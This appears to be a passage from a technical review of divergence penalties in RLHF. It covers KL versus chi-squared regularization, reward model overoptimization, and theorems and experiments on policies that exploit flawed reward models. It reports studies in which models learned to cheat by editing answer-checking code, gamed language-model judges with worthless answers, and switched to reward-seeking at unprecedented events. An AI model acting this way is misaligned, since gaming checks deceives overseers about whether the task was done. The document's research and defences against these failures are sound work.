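The theorem shows that policies with huge rewards and almost no KL exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. When the error is heavy-tailed, reward minus a KL penalty has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, possibly along with true utility.

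As with plan E, ordinary training could not teach a model to produce the extreme outputs until the model had sampled some. An output that occurs once in 10¹⁸ samples is unlikely to appear by chance, and if one did, its score would stand out in the training logs. A system that could work out which outputs the reward model overrates could produce them without first sampling one by chance.

Kwa and colleagues are more worried when developers hold the KL at a fixed level, as some do by adjusting β during training. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. Once exploits provide most of the reward, the policy loses little reward by letting quality fall, which frees more of the allowed KL for exploits. They therefore expect true utility to end up near the base model's level.

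Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce another error. If a trading system's rewards are clipped at both ends, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward, so the system has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

### Replacing the logarithm

If KL is too forgiving of large density ratios, an obvious remedy is to penalize chi-squared divergence instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is a better measure of how much to trust a reward model after training. If C is the policy's average density ratio, or 1 + χ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

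average size of error under π ≤ √( C · average squared error under b ).

Developers can estimate the squared error from base-model samples and use the formula to bound the error after training, but the estimate has to include the rare outputs where the reward is badly wrong.

With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy is

π(x) = b(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − λ)/β ),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward now enters linearly, whereas the KL target uses its exponential. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no output becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before. Under the KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

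In the trading example, the difference is large:

| β | Probability of E, KL penalty | True utility, KL penalty | Probability of E, chi-squared penalty | True utility, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | −3.16 | 0.5% | 1.62 |
| 1 | 70.4% | −69.58 | 0.9% | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 99.95% | −99.95 | 1.7% | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | −100.00 | 7.2% | −3.84 |

The same β can allow different amounts of optimization under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare policies with similar proxy rewards. The chi-squared policy at β = 1 has an expected proxy reward of 2.61 and a true utility of 1.59, while the KL policy at β = 2 has a proxy reward of 2.62 and a true utility of −3.16. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a higher true utility than either, at 2.29, with a slightly lower proxy reward of 2.51. The chi-squared penalty never beats copying the traders in this example, because it still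 favours plan E more than any other plan.

Huang and colleagues give a case in which the data cannot reveal the error. There are n human comparisons and four possible responses. One response is safe, with base probability 0.5 and reward 0.5. Two are rare, with base probability 1/(2n) each, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. The fourth also has reward 0. There is a reasonable chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may confuse them.

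With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the optimal KL-penalized policy for this mistaken reward model chooses the worthless rare response about 60% of the time, and its true reward is 0.20. The optimal policy with a chi-squared penalty chooses that response 3.5% of the time, and its true reward is 0.48, close to the 0.5 that the safe response guarantees. Tuning β raises the KL-penalized policy's true reward only to about 0.42.

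The practical method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to applying chi-squared and KL penalties together. The KL penalty is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, and the algebra behind DPO then fails.

The resulting policy provably does nearly as well as any policy the base model covers well, meaning any policy with a small average density ratio relative to the base model. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a class of policies that includes the optimum. If preferences can be more general, for example circular, no algorithm can guarantee this.

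In an experiment on summarization, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

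In the first row, which uses the standard setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. The new method fails much less badly when developers choose too small a β or train for too long. Some of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since the chi-squared policies also stayed closer to the base model in KL at the same β. Developers who don't know where overoptimization begins would still benefit, but the evidence is limited to one small model and one task.

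### Best-of-n without a penalty for extra samples

Best-of-n sampling limits every density ratio to n, so the average density ratio is also at most n. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on base samples, the average size of its error on the chosen output is therefore at most ε√n. For example, if ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 with 100 samples and 1 with 10,000. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the second limit is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

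Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this growth can happen, with the loss in some cases growing in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is good, but also that one of them exploits an error in the reward model. Even with the best n, the loss can shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the reward model's error ε falls, whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε.

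The alternative samples from the chi-squared policy without retraining the model. It draws n outputs to estimate λ, then considers outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises with its reward, so a very high score no longer guarantees selection. β controls how cautious the method is, while n controls only the amount of computation. Once n is large enough, drawing more samples cannot push performance below a fixed guarantee. The n required grows roughly as R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for sampling from the KL target in the same way.

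They tested this on three sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, with 8,192 samples per question. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers chose its best β but did not tune the number of samples for best-of-n.

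Huang and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the small differences. According to the theory, a well-tuned best-of-n should be nearly optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. They expect larger differences on tasks such as judging whole proofs, where quality varies more.

### Actions or the states they lead to

A penalty can compare the actions two policies choose or the states they reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty on states, on the grounds that small changes in actions can greatly change which states a system reaches.

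Suppose a car drives beside a cliff for 1,000 steps. At each step, a trusted driver has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving over the edge, and a new policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The KL between their action distributions is about 0.006 nats at each step before a fall. But the new policy has a 63% chance of going over the edge during the drive, compared with 0.1% for the trusted driver. It spends about 37% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, compared with 0.05%. The chi-squared divergence between their state distributions is at least 270.

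A penalty on actions can also be too strict. If two doors lead into the same room, a policy that uses the left door takes very different actions from one that uses the right door, even though both spend nearly all their time in the same places.

The chi-squared penalty also allows a guarantee based on correlation. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over the states that the reference policy visits, and assume it is positive. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

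true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ.

For example, if ρ is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the policy needed a χ² of 9 for the same proxy gain, the true reward might fall. In the trading example, plan E lowers the correlation over the traders' choices to about −0.02, so there is no guarantee. A designer who had never seen E would calculate a correlation of 1.

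*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that optimizing a bad proxy with a divergence penalty can give better true performance than optimizing it without one. But performance gets close to the best possible only if the reference policy or the proxy is good enough. Weakening the penalty to allow more improvement also lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors again, so the paper proposes correcting the proxy reward instead.

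Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result also applies to a KL penalty on states, so comparing states instead of actions doesn't remove KL's weakness. This choice matters less for a language model, because each state is the whole text so far and the penalties for each token already add up to a penalty on finished texts. A developer who wants stronger protection against rare, disastrous texts therefore has to change the measure, for instance to chi-squared divergence or a limit on the density ratio.

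## When the trusted distribution is itself a learned guess

The bounds in the previous section depend on the probability of a disaster under the base distribution. But the base distribution is usually a model that imitates trusted people, and the model may do things those people never would. Cohen and colleagues examine what happens when a system maximizes reward while staying close to such a model.

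They start with a proof that uses only two outcomes. As the section on imitation showed, a base model can be very close to a trusted person in forward KL and still occasionally take an action that the person never takes. If the fine-tuned policy copies that model exactly, its KL from the model is zero, but its KL from the person is infinite. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. KL does not obey it, so a policy that is close to the model can be far from the person even when the model is close to the person.

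An exact copy of the base model takes the forbidden action only as often as the base model does, but reward training can make the action much more common. The earlier imitator chooses plan E 2% of the time, although the traders it copies never do. A KL penalty towards the traders' real behaviour would keep E's probability at zero for any β, but with the same penalty towards the imitator, the best policy at β = 2 chooses E about 53% of the time and is only 1.45 nats from the imitator.

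### A switch that the imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrator's next action. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler programs count for more, and Bayes' rule updates the weights. Trusted people choose the first actions, then an agent takes over and maximizes a reward, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime.

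The proof has five steps:

1. Choose an event E that has never happened and that a short program can recognize.
2. Take any program on the imitator's list and write a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts nearly optimal pursuit of the reward. The variant is on the list too, because the list contains every program. It is Δ bits longer than the original, which is the space needed to describe E, the reward, a target level of reward and a search procedure.
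3. Until E happens, the variant and the original make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. The variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
4. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
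5. A policy that switches to reward-seeking at E is therefore at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator, however long it continues.

(The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

Δ depends on how complicated the switch is, not on the demonstrator's character, so switching uses as much of the KL budget with a careful demonstrator as with a reckless one. An agent that copies the imitator until E happens uses none of that budget while it waits.

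If Δ were 20 bits, a policy that always switched would diverge from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats. Under a limit of 5 nats, a policy could still switch about 41% of the time. A limit on the density ratio would be stricter. If the imitator switches with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, a policy with a density ratio limit of 100 would switch less than 0.01% of the time. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the imitator's probability, which could be higher.

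In reality, Δ may be much larger than 20. If the search procedure and the rest took 1,000 bits, the switch could require as many as 693 nats, far more than a developer would allow for one reply. However, the policy uses these nats only once, and a limit that grows by 0.01 nats per token reaches 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens.

The theorem does not show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful or that training would find it. If the reward were exactly right, an easy way to get nearly optimal reward would be good. Cohen and colleagues are concerned about rewards that an agent can maximize only by doing something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal, and about agents clever enough to notice this.

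### More data hardly raises the safe threshold

In the theorem, more demonstrations do little to justify a larger KL budget, even though they normally improve an imitator. They help only by using up simple events, so that the agent has to wait for one that takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this slow growth, they suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one in your second month of life.

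The agent's step count gives a rough idea of the rate. For an agent that has taken a million steps, reaching step 2²⁰ is an unprecedented event, and the exponent 20 has five binary digits. After a trillion steps, the next power of two is 2⁴⁰, and 40 has six binary digits. With a million times as much experience, this kind of event takes about one more bit to describe, which adds about 0.7 nats to the penalty for the switch.

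As a practical parallel, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open, pretrained language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base model for the KL limit. A separate classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and this score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

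They first tried the usual fixed penalty on each token but could not find a setting that worked. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and let it choose how much of it to use on each token. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

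With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because after that the transcript already showed a pattern of silence and Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence. The teacher also used some of its budget to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for this switch, and the teacher was silent less reliably.

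GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and in each comparison it usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

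The 10-nat agents also suggest how far the base model is from real people. A policy is 10 nats from the base model if it always does something the base model would do with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly meets remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, these agents were within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing it imitates. They did not count such conversations, so this is a guess.

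Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average KL per token, but the 10-nat agents left replies empty about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents did so more often. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but it led to more empty replies. The switch to empty replies uses up KL only once, and a longer conversation leaves more room after it. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

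The experiment leaves important parts of the theory untested. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the result does not support the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple in general. The teacher fell silent early in the conversation and did not wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment used only one base model, so it could not show how the safe budget changes with more training data.

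### Regularizing to a pessimistic imitator

The proposed remedy is to replace the base model with the imitator from the 2022 work of Cohen and colleagues, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate model gives it and asks for help with the rest. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is a leading candidate, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any policy π,

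KL(π ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator).

The minimum cannot exceed the probability that the true model assigns, so the variants that predict a switch to reward-seeking no longer matter, and a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the real demonstrator. A policy at any finite KL from the imitator still cannot take actions that the demonstrator would never take.

The remedy closes the gap between the model and the person, but it does not fix the weaknesses of KL itself. A KL divergence of 10 nats can still be enough to make a very rare disaster likely. Staying close to human behaviour may also limit how capable the agent becomes.

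No practical version existed in 2024. The exact imitator is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate it was an open question. An ensemble of neural networks could stand in for the leading candidates, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe was possible, unless there was a strong argument that the ensemble covered every relevant possibility.

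*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related, more practical method. The designers supply k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates that output's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. For example, if s is 2 and an output has probabilities of 0.4, 0.01 and 0.01 under three models, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.01/0.14, or about 7%. After R rejections, the algorithm gives no answer.

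With consensus sampling, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. This is the quantilizer's bound with R in place of 1/q. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It returned nothing for 37% of prompts at R = 1 and answered every prompt at R = 4. The test was easy because the bad source put all its probability on its doctored picture.

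For long texts, even harmless language models may share so little probability that the algorithm almost always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less. One version tosses a coin after R rejections and, half the time, returns one of the rejected outputs. Neither the original algorithm nor the modified one helps if the models share a fault. Several models trained on the same human text could all give some probability to the same simple exploit, and either algorithm could then return it.

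*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This avoids relying on a learned imitator, but designers then have to trust that the reward model is pessimistic about the right outputs.

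### Do real models leave less room for exploits?

One objection to the theorem is that neural networks do not search over programs of every length. Training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure, so a real imitator might generalize quite differently from Solomonoff induction. *Proof idea* outlines a possible answer, suggesting that Bayesian learning over a transformer's parameters may be equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. The post describes this as an early sketch that readers should not take too seriously. *From SLT to AIT* explains that such a link is appealing because Solomonoff induction comes with a theory of prediction in situations unlike the training data, which are the dangerous ones.

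Some real imitators behave in the opposite way to the idealized one. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied networks that predict a robot's next movement as a normal distribution. Far from the demonstrations, where the network should be least certain, its predicted standard deviation shrank almost to zero, which makes a KL penalty extremely large. If the policy and imitator have the same standard deviation and their average actions differ by 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when it is 0.001. The penalty holds the policy to the imitator's guess even where the guess is bad, and training becomes slow and unstable.

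Rudner and colleagues fixed this overconfidence with an imitator whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their robots learned much better. But the theorem's agent exploits that kind of uncertainty. An overconfident imitator blocks harmful departures as well as useful ones, so making it appropriately uncertain gives a reward-seeking policy more freedom to make both.

Good generalization on average would not be enough either, because the agent looks for exceptions. In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. Mixtral predicts ordinary conversation well, but the agent still found an easy way to behave as people rarely do.

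### Exploits that training can amplify

The gap between the base model and the trusted people matters most if the base model already contains ways to exploit the reward. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) argue that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. Those behaviours could include reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* points out that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data and may already have done so.

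A small amount of cheating in the demonstrations can be enough to make a model learn to cheat later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the code that checked the answers, which the models could edit. When reinforcement learning began without any fine-tuning first, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the check, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but several learned to during reinforcement learning, and two ended with cheating rates above 96%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters never learned to cheat. The fault lay with the demonstrator, o4-mini, and the filter let its cheating through because it relied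 on the same proxy that o4-mini had exploited.

Whether training amplifies an exploit also depends on how often the starting model produces it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket. The original model produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and 300 steps of training without a KL penalty did not amplify them. The researchers then added such answers to the fine-tuning data. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit to spread in only six of those runs.

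These results support the claim that training amplifies what the base model already does, although current training can miss rare exploits that the theorem's agent would find. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about the reward comes to dominate even when it is very unlikely at first, if the training tasks are diverse enough.

A model's starting rate of hacking does not, by itself, reliably predict how training will change its behaviour. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 coding runs and found that a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to make hacking its main behaviour. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing. Training also does not always increase hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), ordinary coding practice lowered two models' hacking rates on one benchmark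 below their starting levels. On another benchmark, the rates after ordinary practice were 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded hacking.

A strong enough KL penalty can prevent amplification, but it can also prevent useful learning. In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the untrained model had a measured hacking rate of zero, and reinforcement learning taught it to hack. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but mostly by keeping the model from learning much at all, and its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

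## What experiments show as optimization and models scale up

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model, but developers also need to know when it has moved too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provided the first careful measurements in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model's scores to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which stands in for true utility. The design leaves out another source of error, the difference between what human judges prefer and what people actually want.

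### Two fitted curves

As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Simple curves describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the curve is

R(d) = d · (a − c · d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d · (a − c · ln d).

R is the gain over the starting model's average gold score, in standard deviations. The constants a and c depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how useful the proxy is at first, and c measures how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found these forms by trial and error rather than deriving them. However, they chose the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 samples, and it still fitted well at up to 60,000.

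The next table shows a best-of-n curve with invented constants, a = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The peak is at d = a/(2c) = 2, or 4 nats. The curve is flat near the peak, so a developer who drew 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose little.

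The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1). With a = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of about 20 nats, and the gain falls to zero at about 148 nats. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A KL limit that works for one method may be badly wrong for another.

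These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single question, the gold score can fall and then rise again as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

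### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, *a* stayed nearly the same and only *c* changed, so larger reward models mainly delayed the decline. More human-style comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

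A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The result is weak evidence about current models because it comes from only two policies, both small by current standards.

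### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at any given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, much like stopping training early.

This result fits the mathematics of the penalty. The penalty's target distribution has the highest possible expected proxy reward for its KL, which helps only if the extra proxy reward reflects better quality. Developers also can't locate the peak from the penalty alone, so they still need an independent measure of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

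Fresh feedback could move the peak. Suppose developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model before each round. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of c · d · ln k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at 20 nats from 0.90 to about 2.1. The 2022 experiments did not test this prediction.

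### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

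For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. With weak penalties, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve. The exact formula therefore matters less than the rise and fall.

The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that someone has compared. Suppose judges contradict each other about two responses and never see a third. Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two and a policy that always gives the third both minimize the loss. Similarly, if judges had compared only trading plans A to D, shrinking those four probabilities by the same factor would free any amount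 of probability for plan E without changing the loss.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. This is compatible with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models made optimization safer in the 2022 experiments too.

### Can more samples make things better again?

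Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can get worse as n grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

The theorem holds if we add the condition that quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Without that condition, the true reward can rise, fall and rise again as we draw more samples. Suppose that, when we rank responses by proxy reward, the bottom 50% are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. A single sample is good 40% of the time, the best of 3 is good 61% of the time, the best of 30 is good only 7% of the time, and the best of 3,000 is good 95% of the time. So without the condition, a developer who sees steady improvement up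 to 1,000 samples can't rule out a later fall.

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, then used them to select among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When overoptimization occurred, they could avoid most of the damage by choosing the best number of samples, n, or by using soft best-of-n, which sometimes returns a response other than the highest-scoring one. In a simpler test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more samples, a tuned version of soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy was wrong from the start, the best choice was not to optimize.

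Tuning n requires true reward scores for a sample of responses. In the trading example, the best n is 6, with an expected true utility of 2.36. But a developer who tuned n on 100 of the traders' plans would probably never see plan E, and would conclude that a larger n is always better.

### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

Developers of reasoning models no longer need a learned reward model for many maths problems, because a program can check the final answer against a known solution. The open training recipe *DAPO* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and presents this as a way to avoid reward hacking.

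DAPO also removes the KL penalty, but for a different reason. Its designers considered the restriction unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a corrected form of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, argues that a reward from a rule-based checker should remain accurate as the model's answers change, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping the model close to its starting point.

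Some evidence supports this argument. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based checkers with small language models that judged maths answers. One of these models, trained for the job, was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, its rewards diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, used as an independent judge. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. The rule-based checker stayed reliable.

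But a checker can be perfectly accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In the trading example, the profit figures are correct, and a program could verify them. The reward omits the market crash, however, and measuring profit more accurately would not reveal it. The argument for removing the penalty is therefore much stronger for a maths problem with one right answer than for an agent whose actions have side effects.

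### Keeping the penalty, or moving its anchor

Other researchers found practical reasons to keep a KL penalty. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles images and text, with and without the penalty. Without it, the model's score on a visual maths test rose faster at first but later fell. With it, the score kept rising, and the model did better on general tests.

In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model did best on spatial reasoning with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, averaging 73.7% on one benchmark. Removing the penalty lowered performance. A chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient did worse than no penalty on several subtasks, including judging depth and distance. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which penalty is safer.

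*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a KL penalty during long training runs because it stabilized training and preserved variety. But as the policy moved away from the reference model, the penalty came to dominate and progress slowed. The paper therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

These resets gradually remove the original base distribution's influence on the policy. If training fully converges, the first round produces a policy proportional to b(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The second round uses that policy as its base, so it produces one proportional to b(x) · exp(2r(x)/β). After k rounds, the result matches a single round at β/k. In the trading example at β = 2, plan E's probability is 5.3% after the first round, 70% after the second and 99.95% after the fourth. The KL measured from that round's reference model could look modest every time.

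### What 2026 recipes do

Published recipes from 2026 still differ. *FIPO* (2026) builds on DAPO and has no explicit KL penalty. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also omits the penalty when using GRPO to train a model to check mathematical proofs. Its reward comes from another language model, which compares each verdict with a reference. The argument for omitting the penalty when rewards are rule-based doesn't cover this recipe, since a policy can exploit a language model judge.

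*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps a KL penalty in its GRPO baseline. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on a task with rare rewards, and its error rate grew during training. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had recently generated the training samples, not from the original base model, so it stabilized each update without limiting how far the policy could move in total. The same recipe uses a KL coefficient of 0.001 for grade-school maths problems.

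A coefficient that small restrains the policy very little. At β = 0.01, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds under the target distribution by about 3 × 10⁴³. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 10⁴³⁴, and a policy could move up to 1,000 nats from the reference policy to gain one point. These figures are rough, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. Still, including a KL penalty in a recipe doesn't necessarily keep the policy close to the reference policy.

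Commercial developers publish few such details about their strongest models, so these examples don't establish what the leading laboratories do.

### Does training stay close by itself?

Removing the penalty might matter less if reinforcement learning tends to stay near the base model anyway, as *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues. The paper compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. It found that, for the same success on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the model less and preserved more of its earlier abilities, even without an explicit KL penalty.

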